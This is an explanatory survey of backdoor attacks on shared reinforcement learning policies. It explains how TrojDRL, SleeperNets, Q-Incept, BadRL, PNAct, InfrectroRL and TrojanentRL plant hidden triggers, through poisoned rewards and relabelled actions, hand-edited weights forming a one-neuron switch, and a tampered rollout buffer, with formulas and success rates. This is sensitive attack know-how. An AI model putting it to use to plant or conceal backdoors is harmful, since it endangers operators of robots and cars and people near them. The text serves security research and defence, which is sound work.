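# Backdoors in shared reinforcement learning policies: how they are planted, whether fine-tuning removes them, and how a borrowed model can be checked

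## How trained policies are shared and how one can carry a backdoor

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Engineers use it to train software that plays video games, controls robots and drives cars. Training produces a policy, a function that maps what the program observes to the action it takes and is now usually a neural network. Good policies are expensive to train, so people share them, along with the simulators and code that produce them.

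A backdoor, also called a trojan, is a hidden rule in such a policy. When a chosen signal, called the trigger, appears in the input, the policy misbehaves in a way an attacker picked in advance. Otherwise it works normally, so someone who downloads the policy and tries it out will see it work.

### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts on an environment. At each time step, the agent receives a state, which describes the situation, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that rates the step. In the Atari game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, the state is the picture on the screen, the actions move the paddle, and the reward is the points scored. Often the agent receives only part of the state, called an observation, such as the view from a robot's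 camera.

Researchers write all this down as a Markov decision process, the tuple (S, A, T, R, γ). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. The transition function T gives the probability of each possible next state once the agent takes a given action in a given state. R is the reward function. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action and not on the earlier history. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts now. Training adjusts the policy, written π, to make the expected discounted return as large as possible:

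J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, so an action that earns no immediate reward can still be the right one if it leads to rewards later. The value of a state s, written V_π(s), is the expected return from s onwards if the agent follows π.

### From source code to a deployed policy

People borrow trained policies mainly because training from scratch is expensive. Repeating the training of AlphaStar, a program that plays StarCraft at grandmaster level, would cost several million dollars, according to *Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022). Even the standard academic exercise, five training runs on each of some 50 Atari games, uses more than 1,000 days of graphics-processor time. Reusing a trained agent takes far less computation. Agarwal and colleagues took agents that had nearly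 stopped improving after 200 million frames of play and trained them for one million more at a lower learning rate. This raised the agents' normalised score across ten games by half. Further training like this, on the user's own task or data, is called fine-tuning.

Suppose a small firm wants a wheeled robot to find its way across a warehouse. *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a system is usually built. The firm starts with public source code from a site such as GitHub, or a trained network from one such as Hugging Face. It then adds libraries that run the learning algorithm, store the agent's experience and reshape its observations. Engineers seldom edit this code, because even small changes can ruin performance.

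Next, the firm needs a simulator, where crashes do no damage. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* that common robotics simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet take in an action and return the next state, while the user's own code computes the reward. If the task involves other agents, the firm also needs opponents to train against, and it may download those too. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026) treat such ready-made opponents as a separate weak point in *Fox in the Henhouse*. Training then takes place on the firm's machines, on rented ones, or at a company paid to do the whole job. It produces a checkpoint, a saved file of the network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), often with the settings and code needed to load it.

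Checkpoints are easy to share. For Stable-Baselines3, a library of reinforcement learning algorithms, Hugging Face documents a single function that saves a model, evaluates it, writes a descriptive page called a model card, records a video of the agent and uploads everything. Another function downloads the model as one zip file. The library's developers keep a collection of more than 150 trained agents on the Hugging Face Hub. A downstream user, meaning the person or organisation that downloads a model and builds on it, can read the scores and watch the video before choosing. But the uploader ran the evaluation and chose its environment, so even accurate scores may cover only situations in which the policy behaves as expected.

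Reinforcement learning policies are a small part of the models shared publicly. Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 2 million public models of all kinds on its hub in 2025. Robot policies are now shared too, through libraries such as LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source library for training, running and exchanging them. NVIDIA contributes models and tools to LeRobot. Training environments are also shared. Meta and Hugging Face announced a common hub for them in *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025), aimed at agents that use tools such as terminals and browsers. By June 2026 a committee from nine organisations was coordinating the project.

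The firm may be relying on a stranger's work at every step. A stranger's influence on the finished policy depends on which part they supplied.

| Borrowed part | What a dishonest supplier controls |
|---|---|
| Starting code or checkpoint | The weights and settings, before the user trains anything |
| Training library | The observations and rewards that reach the learning algorithm, in every run that uses the library |
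| Simulator | What the agent observes and what follows each action, but usually not the reward |
| Practice opponent | Its own moves in the shared game |
| Outsourced training run | States, actions and rewards throughout |
| Finished checkpoint on a hub | The final weights, including those of a doctored copy under a similar name |

Vyas and colleagues call the earliest compromised stage the point of infection. Suppose a library plants the backdoor. The training run merely carries it out, and a user who throws away the weights and trains again with the same library will get the backdoor back. (Ordinary malware, which attacks the computer that opens a file, is a separate danger on model hubs.)

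### The two aims of a backdoor

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) was the first paper to demonstrate backdoors in deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. Its attacker has two aims, and later work has kept both. The notation follows *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024), with small changes. Let π be an honestly trained policy and π⁺ the backdoored one. Let δ(s) be the state s with the trigger added, and a⁺ the action the attacker wants, called the target action.

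- Attack success: make π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s)), the probability of the target action when the trigger is present, as high as possible on average over states.
- Attack stealth: make |V_π⁺(s) − V_π(s)|, the gap in value between the two policies in the unaltered environment, as small as possible on average over states.

Stealth in this sense requires only that the backdoored policy earn about as much reward as the clean one, even if the two act differently. The formula for success is written for a short list of possible actions, such as left and right. With continuous actions, such as motor commands, no policy will match an exact number every time, so Rathbun and colleagues instead measure the distance between the action taken and the target.

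Kiourti and colleagues also require that a policy trained without tampering perform about as well when the trigger is present as when it is absent. Some patterns disrupt almost any neural network, and this condition distinguishes a planted backdoor from that general weakness.

For images, the usual way to write a trigger is

s' = (1 − m)∘s + m∘Δ

where s is the original image as a grid of pixel values and s' is the image with the trigger. The mask m is a grid of the same size, with ones where the trigger goes and zeros elsewhere. Δ holds the trigger's own pixel values, and ∘ means multiplication entry by entry. Where the mask is 0 the original pixel survives, and where it is 1 the trigger's pixel replaces it. Kiourti and colleagues set the mask to 1 on a 3×3 patch in the upper left corner of the latest frame and filled the patch with one visible shade. The policy receives the ordinary game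 screen with a small square in the corner. The same formula can overwrite a few entries in a list of sensor readings. It does not cover every trigger, though. An opponent's sequence of moves, for example, unfolds over time and has no fixed mask.

### Who can make the trigger appear

To put that square in the corner of a deployed robot's camera image, an attacker has to change the image after the camera takes it and before the network receives it, which requires access to the robot's internal systems. Ashcraft, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoors in DRL*, consider such access unrealistic for most systems.

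Other triggers need no tampering with the input. *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (Ashcraft and Karra, 2021) defines an in-distribution trigger as a pattern found in the set of observations that the environment can produce. It calls a pattern outside that set a simple trigger, though later papers call it an out-of-distribution trigger.

Their main example is a small grid world in which the agent must reach a green square without stepping on orange squares of lava. The trigger is three extra lava squares that form a cross or a T with the main lava "river". During training the attackers, who controlled both the environment and the reward, rewarded the agent for stepping into the cross's lava whenever the cross was in view. The trained agent reached the goal in 97 of 100 test episodes without the cross, and walked to the cross in 94 of 100 episodes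 with it in view. Anyone who can arrange the lava at run time can use this backdoor without tampering with the camera or the software.

A natural trigger also has drawbacks for the attacker. It can appear during the user's own tests, or activate the backdoor at a time the attacker did not choose. It can also be hard to teach, though not in every environment. In a randomised version of the lava world, Ashcraft and colleagues found that only 99 of 741 backdoored models learned the triggered behaviour to a 95% success rate. In a robot-control environment, also with a trigger meant to be natural, 239 of 240 did.

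Some triggers fit neither category well. A sticker on a stop sign may be unlike anything in the training images, yet anyone with a sticker can put it there, although changes in angle or lighting may spoil the effect. Conversely, Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, use a missing brick in Breakout that looks like part of the game but that the game's mechanics practically never produce. They call this trigger in-distribution, but it hardly meets Ashcraft and Karra's stricter definition, and someone would still have to alter the picture or the game to show it. For a user judging the danger, the label matters less than what a person must do, physically or in software, to make the trigger appear.

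### Why ordinary testing misses it

If the policy reacts to only one exact pattern in the nine-pixel patch, a tester would have to find it among 256⁹, or about 4.7 × 10²¹, patterns, because each pixel has 256 possible levels. Filling the patch with random pixels a million times a second, the tester would need about 150 million years on average to find the right one.

A real network would probably also react to patches that are close to the trigger. If each pixel can be off by up to ten levels, the chance rises to (21/256)⁹, or about one in six billion. This still assumes that the tester knows where the patch is, which a real tester would not.

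In ordinary testing, the tester lets the policy play the game and does not try even random pixels. The patch never appears in that corner during normal play, so a thousand more episodes would not reveal the backdoor. The theory behind several attacks assumes that normal play never shows the trigger. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues require that triggered states and normal states do not overlap, although they note that in practice triggered states need only be sufficiently rare. If the two sets do not overlap, a policy can perform flawlessly in every state the tester visits and still respond to the trigger. A tester who has the weights can do better than chance by searching for input changes that make the policy misbehave, a method called trigger inversion.

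### How a policy differs from a classifier

Much of the early research on backdoors and defences against them dealt with image classifiers, which are networks that label pictures. A policy's action helps determine the next state, which shapes the next action, and so on to the end of the episode, whereas a classifier's mistake on one picture does not affect which picture comes next.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quantifies how errors compound in policies that learn by copying an expert. If the copy errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, because one mistake can lead to situations the expert never demonstrated. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the expected number of mistakes is 0.1 if errors have no consequences and 10 in the worst case.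 This result concerns accidental errors, and the damage grows much more slowly where the policy can recover within a few steps. A backdoor does harm through the same chain of consequences, but the attacker can choose when it starts. A car that pulls into a junction at the wrong time may get no chance to recover, even if the trigger lasted a single step.

A policy's outputs are also harder to check than a classifier's. The owner of a classifier usually has a set of pictures with known labels and can compare them with the output one by one. For a policy, several actions may be equally good in a given state, and the value of each may become clear only much later. Vyas and colleagues list this lack of an absolutely correct action as one reason backdoors in policies are hard to find. Many defences built for classifiers need true samples for comparison, and *Recover Triggered States* (2023) notes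 that most reinforcement learning tasks cannot supply them. Vyas and colleagues assume that the user has the trained network, its weights and a clean copy of the environment, but not the computing power to train again. Such a user can easily measure the total reward in the clean environment, but an attacker takes care to leave that reward unchanged.

The search for a trigger is also larger. In competitive games, the trigger may be a series of opponent moves of unknown length and with continuous values (*PolicyCleanse*, 2022). In that setting, the defender also has no access to the value network, which estimated the value V of each state during training and could have shown which states were rated unusually high.

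## Poisoned training runs: TrojDRL, SleeperNets and Q-Incept

Suppose the warehouse firm pays another company to train its policy and receives only the finished network. The training company can change any observation, action or reward before the learning algorithm uses it. An intruder on the firm's own training machine could do the same. Either can plant a backdoor by poisoning the run, which means adding the trigger to a small share of the training steps and altering their data so that the target action looks best.

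### TrojDRL: a patch and two rewards

Kiourti and colleagues attacked an actor-critic algorithm, which trains two networks together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates the value V of each state. Training makes an action more likely when its advantage is high:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. The advantage is how much Q(s, a) exceeds V(s), the policy's average expected return from that state. If the attacker gave a reward of +1 in every triggered state regardless of the action, V would rise along with Q and the reward would not favor any action. TrojDRL therefore gives +1 for the target action and −1 for any other.

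The strong attacker in the paper is an outsourced trainer, who can change states, actions and rewards. This attacker stamps the patch on the game screen at regular intervals, forcing the agent to take the target action on half of those steps and a different action on the other half, so that the data contain many examples of both. The weak attacker supplies a tampered environment and can change only states and rewards, so must wait for the agent to try the target action by itself. In a third, untargeted version, the attacker substitutes random actions and rewards them all, which teaches the agent to act erratically when the patch appears.

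The targeted attacks succeeded with 20,000 poisoned states out of 80 million, or 0.025%. Across six Atari games, the backdoored agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was present. Kiourti and colleagues also measured how long an agent survived in Breakout once they began stamping the patch on every state. The strong attacker's agent lost a life after 24 states on average and the weak attacker's after 26, while a clean agent with the same patch lasted 723. About 20 states pass between hits of the ball, so the backdoored agents usually missed within a hit or two. Without the patch, the strong attacker's agent lasted 660 states and the weak attacker's 621, against 613 for the clean agent. The weak attacker did almost as well as the strong one, so being able to force actions added little in this game. To use the backdoor after delivery, someone must be able to write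 pixels into the image the policy receives.

### Why a fixed bonus can fail

Take γ = 0.99, and suppose the target action leads to a state worth 20 less than the state that the best action leads to. In a triggered state, training compares two sums:

Q(target) = reward for target + 0.99 × V(state after target)

Q(best) = reward for best + 0.99 × V(state after best)

The target action has the higher value only if its reward exceeds the other action's by more than 0.99 × 20 = 19.8. TrojDRL's rewards are +1 and −1, a gap of 2, which can outweigh a loss of at most about 2.02 in the value of the next state. One wrong move in Breakout seldom lowers the next state's value that much, because the paddle usually has time to recover.

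Raising the bonus does not work for every task. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues prove that whatever rewards of +c and −c the attacker chooses, there is some task in which ignoring the target action still earns more reward in the long run. A large bonus can also spoil the policy's ordinary behaviour. If each triggered state offers a chance to collect +c, the agent may learn to take longer routes that pass through more of them.

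Their tests in Car Racing, a driving game, show the trade-off. With c = 5, the weak form of TrojDRL reached an attack success rate of only 18.1%, and the agent kept 96.2% of a clean agent's return. Doubling c raised the success rate to 73.0% but cut the return to 26.6% of a clean agent's, which is so low that a customer would probably reject the agent.

### SleeperNets: a reward computed from what came next

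SleeperNets adjusts the bonus to the situation. The attacker waits until an episode ends, picks some steps at random, adds the trigger to their stored observations and rewrites their rewards before the learning algorithm reads them. The attacker does not touch the actions. In the theoretical version, the new reward at a triggered step t is

r′ₜ = 1[aₜ = a⁺] − γV(sₜ₊₁)

The first term is 1 if the agent took the target action and 0 otherwise. The second term subtracts the discounted value of the next state. Training adds that value back when computing the return, so it cancels out, leaving only the 1 or 0.

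Suppose the best action in the example above leads to a state worth 30 and the target action leads to a state worth 10. The target action receives a reward of 1 − 9.9 = −8.9, and the best action receives 0 − 29.7 = −29.7. The gap is 20.8, which is 1 more than the required 19.8. The attacker does not need to know in advance how harmful the target action will be, because the formula adjusts for the harm.

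A second correction removes the agent's incentive to delay by changing the reward one step earlier, so that reaching a triggered state is worth exactly as much as reaching the same state without the trigger.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that, in the altered task's triggered states, a policy is optimal if and only if it takes the target action with probability 1. In ordinary states, a policy is optimal if and only if it is optimal in the clean task. An algorithm that finds the best policy for the poisoned task will therefore produce one that takes the target action whenever the trigger appears and otherwise performs as well as any clean policy can. The proof assumes that triggered states never occur naturally and that the attacker knows V. In practice, training only approaches the optimum, and the attacker estimates V by adding up the discounted rewards in the rest of the recorded episode.

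The experimental results came close to the theory's predictions. Rathbun and colleagues measured attack success by taking a clean episode, adding the trigger to every observation and computing how often the policy chose the target action. SleeperNets reached 100% in all six environments, which included a driving task, a simulated robot car and Bitcoin trading, and its agents kept at least 96.5% of a clean agent's return. The weak form of TrojDRL reached 57.2% on Highway Merge, where a car must make room for another joining the road. SleeperNets also pauses poisoning whenever its success rate is at 100%, which cut the poisoning rate in Breakout to 0.001%.

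The attack did need some tuning. Its practical version keeps c as a multiplier on the first term, and on Highway Merge the success rate stayed below 34% when the attacker set c to a small value.

The attacker needs access to the machine that stores the training data, and someone must be able to alter the policy's input at run time. In the robot car example, the trigger is a set of laser-sensor readings that show four vases around the car, in a world that contains only one.

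### Q-Incept: rewriting what the agent did

A reward of −29.7 is conspicuous if the task's rewards normally lie between 0 and 1. In *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024) point out this weakness in their own earlier method, SleeperNets. In the Atari game Q*bert, whose rewards lie in that range, both SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards as high as +6 and as low as −5. A one-line check for values outside the range would catch them. Many training programs also routinely clip rewards to a narrow range, which disables the attack even if nobody is looking for one.

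Their example of the difficulty is a task with one decision. The ordinary action leads to a reward of +1 on every later step, for a discounted total of γ/(1 − γ) = 99 when γ = 0.99. The target action ends the episode with no reward. If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker can offer at most 1 for the target action, which is far less than 99. Forcing the agent to take the target action during training, as TrojDRL's strong attacker does, doesn't help, because it only makes the agent experience the bad outcome more often.

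Q-Incept instead falsifies the record of which action the agent took. Suppose a car drives forward and stays safely on the road. After the episode, the attacker adds the trigger to the stored observation and changes the recorded action from "forward" to "turn right". The data now contain a right turn, made with the trigger in view, followed by safe driving. In the one-decision task, the target action appears to earn 1 + 99 = 100, compared with 99 for the ordinary action. All the rewards are within the normal range.

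The trick needs steps on which the agent took a good action. To find them, the attacker trains a separate value network on the clean data from the same run and mostly selects steps that went unusually well or unusually badly. On good steps, the attacker changes the recorded action to the target action and sets the reward to the highest seen so far. Bad steps keep their original action and get the lowest reward, so ignoring the trigger appears to earn little. Rathbun and colleagues prove the same two guarantees as for SleeperNets, now with rewards inside their normal limits, but the proof assumes that the attacker knows the best action in every state.

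They then compared the three attacks while keeping all rewards within the observed range. The table gives the average attack success rate over five training runs, measured as the probability that the agent takes the target action when the trigger is present.

| Environment | Poisoning rate | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
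| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Safety Car (robot navigation) | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| CAGE-2 (network defence) | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway Merge | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

Breakout was by far the easiest environment to poison. Rathbun and colleagues attribute this to how little each move matters, since the player can often stand still for several steps without harm. In Frogger, where the player guides a frog across a busy road, one wrong step can be fatal. Breakout has been a standard test since TrojDRL, but success there is therefore weak evidence that an attack will work elsewhere.

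Most of the attack's success came from the relabelling. Without it, the success rate on CAGE-2 stayed below 5%. Clean performance mostly matched or beat that of agents poisoned by the other two attacks, though in Pacman the average return was about 12% lower, with wide variation between runs.

Highway Merge resisted the attack under conditions that a defender might copy. The target action, merging right, tends to cause a crash, which ends the episode. All rewards are positive, so the attacker cannot impose a penalty. Training is also short, so the attacker's value network has little time to learn. When Rathbun and colleagues gave the attacker a pretrained network, the attack's success rate rose to 93.4%. An intruder might not have such a network, but a company hired to train the policy could easily prepare one.

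An intruder using Q-Incept would also slow the victim's machine. Training on Q*bert ran at 730 steps a second under Q-Incept, compared with 1,038 under SleeperNets. In two of the seven environments, the trigger was an extra yes-or-no entry that the researchers added to the observation. This allows a clean comparison of attacks but doesn't show how anyone would set the entry on a deployed system.

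### BadRL: fewer poisoned steps

Cui, Han and colleagues designed *BadRL* to poison as few states as possible. The attacker estimates how much return the agent would lose in each state by taking the target action instead of the best one, and poisons only the states with the largest estimated losses. The attacker also tunes the trigger's pixels so that learning the backdoor pushes the network's weights in much the same direction as learning the game.

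BadRL poisoned 0.003% of training steps in Pong and Breakout and 0.002% in Q*bert and Space Invaders. At 0.003%, a run as long as TrojDRL's would contain 2,400 poisoned steps. In all four games, BadRL's policies took the target action in 100% of triggered states. TrojDRL's policies did so in 99.4% of triggered states in Pong, but only 26.8% in Breakout, 35.3% in Q*bert and 15.9% in Space Invaders. BadRL also uses the trigger sparingly at run time. In Breakout, the attacker showed it on 0.47% of steps, at the moments when a wrong move does the most damage, and the agent's score fell by 85%.

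BadRL needs more access to achieve this economy. Its attacker must practise beforehand in a simulator of the task, and in the main experiments also overrides the agent's actions during training. Rathbun and colleagues note that tuning the trigger requires gradients from the victim's own network. When they replaced the tuned trigger with a fixed pattern, BadRL's success rate was 47.2% on Q*bert and 0.2% on Highway Merge, worse than TrojDRL on both. A likely reason is that the target action is hardest to teach in the states where it hurts most, because the bonus there has to cover a loss of 20 rather than 2.

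### PNAct: a backdoor that breaks safety limits

In safe reinforcement learning, a policy must earn reward while keeping its total cost below a threshold. The environment returns a cost when, for example, a robot enters a hazardous area. *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds a backdoor that makes the policy exceed the threshold but leaves the reward alone. The attacker trains the model, either as an outsourced trainer or to publish it for download.

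The attacker starts with two finished policies, a safe one and an unsafe one that cares only about reward. The backdoored policy learns to copy the unsafe policy when the trigger is present and the safe policy otherwise. In each case it also learns to avoid what the other policy would do. The part of the training loss that does this is

L = λ·J(π(s), a_copy) − (1 − λ)·J(π(s), a_avoid)

J measures how far the policy's action is from the given action, and λ sets the balance between copying and avoiding. The attacker doesn't need to falsify rewards because they write the loss function.

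In the experiments, a simulated robot had to reach a goal among eight hazards and five vases. The trigger was the vases arranged in a cross, so anyone who can move them can activate the backdoor without touching the robot's software. The trigger appeared roughly once in every 5 to 25 training episodes, a far higher poisoning rate than in the other attacks. The high rate is less of a problem for this attacker, who runs the training with nobody else watching.

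In one setting, with a cost limit of 25, the average cost was 22.9 without the trigger and 55.2 with it, about the same as for the purely unsafe policy. The reward rose slightly, from 21.0 to 24.3, so a user who monitored only the reward would see nothing wrong.

Guo and colleagues report results for 45 combinations of robot, safe policy and trigger frequency, 40 of which met their criteria for both effectiveness and stealth. Four of the five failures came at the lowest trigger frequency. But the criteria are lenient. One combination passed with an average cost of 24.99 without the trigger and 25.78 with it, a difference well within the noise of 100 episodes.

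*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) tests a backdoor attack on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot. Its triggers are patterns that can be printed on paper, and the attack outperformed earlier backdoor attacks in these tests.

### Does an attacker with this much access need a backdoor?

An attacker who can rewrite a training run could apparently do worse things more simply, such as stealing the model, ruining it or replacing the finished file. Vyas and colleagues argue that existing attacks are "highly impractical beyond academic settings" because the adversary must break into a secured training system, understand private code and manipulate the machine's memory undetected. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun and colleagues make much the same criticism of their own earlier work and develop an attack that never reads or changes the reward.

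The objection is strong when the attacker is an intruder. Someone who breaks into a training machine has to stay hidden for the whole run and has other uses for the access. Even then, unlike theft or sabotage, a backdoor keeps working after the intruder has been locked out.

The objection fails when the seller is dishonest. A company that trains policies for others already has all of this access, because the training runs on its own machines, and the customer never sees the rewards. A backdoor gives the company control over the policy after delivery, which it would otherwise lack.

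The two attackers also face different limits. An intruder whose victim might inspect the data needs to keep the poisoning rate low and the rewards plausible. A seller can poison any number of steps as long as the finished policy performs well, or can write its own loss function, as in PNAct. Checking reward values would expose SleeperNets on a firm's own machine, but it doesn't help a firm that buys the finished policy.

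The seller's difficulty is in showing the policy the trigger later. Adding a pixel patch requires access to the customer's camera feed, and someone with that access could also mislead many clean policies. Guo and colleagues point out that misleading a clean policy usually takes a carefully computed disturbance, whereas a backdoor responds to a simple fixed pattern. If the trigger is a printed sheet or a rearrangement of objects, the seller needs only someone who can get into the room.

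## A tampered checkpoint and a tampered training library: InfrectroRL and TrojanentRL

An attacker with no access to the training run can still plant a backdoor by tampering with something the user downloads. Vyas and colleagues developed two such attacks. In InfrectroRL, the attacker edits some of a trained policy's weights and uploads the altered checkpoint, perhaps under a name close to the original's. In TrojanentRL, the attacker alters a training library so that any run using it plants the backdoor. The warehouse firm could pick up either backdoor, by downloading the checkpoint or by installing the library.

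Both attacks use a patch of pixels as the trigger, so to activate the backdoor, an attacker needs the same access to the policy's input image as with TrojDRL.

### A switch made from one neuron

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, or neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the total through a simple function. Many networks use ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. If a neuron reads an image with pixel values s₁, s₂ and so on, its output is

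q(s) = ReLU(w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + b)

InfrectroRL makes a randomly chosen neuron in the first layer activate only when the trigger appears. The attacker first sets the neuron's weights to zero for every pixel outside the trigger area, so that nothing elsewhere on the screen can affect it. To make the neuron's weighted sum as large as possible, the attacker then gives each trigger pixel the highest allowed value if its weight is positive and the lowest if it is negative. This step requires the range of pixel values but no sample images, which is why Vyas and colleagues call the attack data-free. Finally, the attacker sets the bias so that the exact pattern gives a small positive output, λ.

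Suppose the trigger area has four pixels, each with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and a weight of 1. The best pattern is four white pixels, which give the largest possible sum, 4. With a bias of −3.9, the neuron outputs 0.1. If one pixel drops to 0.8, the sum falls to 3.8, and adding the bias gives −0.1, which ReLU turns into 0.

In general, the switch stays off whenever

Σ |wₙ(sₙ − Δₙ)| ≥ λ

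where sₙ is a pixel's actual value, Δₙ is its value in the trigger, and the sum runs over the trigger area. In the example, the four pixels together can fall short of white by about 25 of the 255 grey levels before the switch goes off. With weights of 10 and a bias of −39.9, the exact pattern still gives 0.1, but a combined shortfall of three grey levels is enough to turn the switch off. Such a narrow switch is very unlikely to come on by accident. It would also be hard to operate with a printed patch, because a camera seldom reproduces shades that exactly.

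An output of 0.1 is too small to change the policy's decision, so the attacker builds a path that amplifies it. The attacker picks one neuron in each later hidden layer and sets its weights so that it multiplies the previous neuron's output by a fixed factor. If the factor is 10 and there are two more hidden layers, the signal grows from 0.1 to 1 and then to 10. In the output layer, the attacker might give this signal a weight of +10 for the target action and −10 for every other action. The trigger then adds 100 to the target action's score and subtracts 100 from the others. When the policy converts these scores into probabilities, the 200-point swing makes the target action practically certain. When the switch is off, the path carries a zero and the remaining neurons determine the action.

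The edit takes minutes on a graphics processor, whereas training a backdoored policy takes hours or days. The attacker needs no data but must know something about the task. If the chosen corner is often white in the normal game, the backdoor will activate during ordinary play and the user may notice.

### What the edit costs in clean performance

Each neuron on the path used to do some other work, and the policy loses that work. As long as no clean screen turns the switch on, the edited policy acts as the original would with those neurons deleted. Vyas and colleagues use this equivalence to bound the return that the edit can cost. If π is the original policy and π_p is the pruned one,

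|J(π) − J(π_p)| ≤ 2r_max [γd/(1 − γ)² + B/(σ(1 − γ))]

Here r_max is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor. d, between 0 and 1, limits how much the next-state probabilities can differ between the two policies, on average over states. B measures the strength of the connections that pruning removes, and the possible loss is smaller when those connections are weaker. σ is the amount of random variation in the policy's actions.

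With γ = 0.99, the bound is 2(9,900d + 100B/σ). Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the discounted returns of two policies can differ by at most 100. If d is 0.001 and B/σ is 0.01, the bound is 21.8, which limits the loss to about a fifth of that maximum. If d is 0.01 and B/σ is unchanged, the bound is 200, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 100 anyway.

The theorem also assumes a different kind of policy from those in the experiments. It covers policies that use a fully connected network with one hidden layer and draw each action from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, as a robot controller might when choosing a motor command. An Atari policy picks from a short list of joystick moves and usually begins with convolutional layers, which scan the whole image with the same small set of weights. Vyas and colleagues expect the proof to extend easily to deeper fully connected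 networks but leave convolutional ones to future work.

Another mismatch is that the proof prunes one input, such as a single pixel, from the whole network, whereas the attack takes over one neuron in each layer. The bound makes it plausible that a small edit lowers performance only slightly, but the actual drop in Atari has to be measured.

### TrojanentRL: a backdoor in the rollout buffer

TrojanentRL targets the rollout buffer, the part of a training library that stores experience. Many algorithms alternate between playing and learning. While the agent plays, the library records observations, actions and rewards in the buffer, and the learning algorithm then reads them to update the policy. Users rarely inspect the buffer's code, and malicious code there can alter everything the policy learns from.

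The malicious buffer detects a white patch in the corner of the image. When the patch is present, the buffer changes the reward to favour the target action, and otherwise it works normally. The paper is inconsistent about whether the buffer also changes the recorded actions. In the main text, the buffer changes rewards instead of actions, but a table comparing the attacks lists actions among the things it modifies.

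The attack closely resembles the weak version of TrojDRL, apart from its location. Vyas and colleagues used the same kind of actor-critic algorithm and trained for 80 million steps. They poisoned 0.025% of the steps, the same rate as TrojDRL, in every game except Pong, where they poisoned 0.020%. *Angel or Demon* (2026) also treats tampering with a reinforcement learning agent's stored experience as one of two basic ways to plant a backdoor in it.

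The attacker doesn't have to break into the victim's training machine, but does have to get the altered code into a package that the victim installs. Other malicious code has been delivered this way. In the torchtriton incident, attackers got a malicious package to users of the machine learning library PyTorch by exploiting the order in which an installer searches for packages.

TrojanentRL needs fewer privileges than earlier attacks to break in, as Vyas and colleagues say, but once its code is running it has as much control over the training data as a dishonest training company. The code could also steal passwords or files from the training machine, but only a backdoor is carried in the finished policy to robots that never had the library installed.

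### Results in six Atari games

Vyas and colleagues compared their two attacks with TrojDRL and BadRL over 150 episodes, using three measures. Clean data accuracy is the backdoored policy's performance without the trigger, as a percentage of a clean policy's. The attack effectiveness rate is the percentage by which the average score falls when the trigger appears. The attack success rate is the share of actions in triggered episodes that match the target action.

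Each cell below gives the three measures in that order, rounded to the nearest per cent.

| Game | TrojDRL | BadRL | TrojanentRL | InfrectroRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 99 / 88 / 99 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 97 | 100 / 100 / 99 |
| Breakout | 95 / 53 / 27 | 95 / 95 / 90 | 98 / 41 / 30 | 100 / 99 / 100 |
| Q*bert | 78 / 75 / 33 | 76 / 74 / 50 | 90 / 71 / 31 | 85 / 100 / 100 |
| Space Invaders | 95 / 73 / 27 | 79 / 96 / 100 | 98 / 78 / 23 | 100 / 73 / 100 |
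| Seaquest | 76 / 98 / 99 | 92 / 95 / 100 | 76 / 99 / 97 | 87 / 98 / 100 |
| Beam Rider | 90 / 93 / 100 | 95 / 80 / 100 | 91 / 92 / 100 | 94 / 76 / 100 |

InfrectroRL's attack success rate was between 99.25% and 100% in every game. This is expected from its design, since the trigger adds a large fixed amount to the target action's score wherever it appears. In Space Invaders and Beam Rider, the game score fell by only about three quarters even though the agent took the target action every time, because an agent that repeats a single move can still earn some points in these games.

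Vyas and colleagues also varied the attack's settings in four games. A larger amplification factor further lowered the agent's score when the trigger was present. The value of λ made no difference as long as it was positive, and the attack worked with trigger sizes from 1 to 12. The choice of target action hardly mattered, probably because an agent that repeats any one action ends up stuck in a corner or standing still.

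The edit sometimes reduced clean performance, which was 100% in three games but only 87% in Seaquest and 85% in Q*bert. A careful user who knew the original policy's score might notice a 15% loss, although Atari scores vary a lot between episodes. InfrectroRL preserved clean performance better than TrojDRL in all six games and better than BadRL in four.

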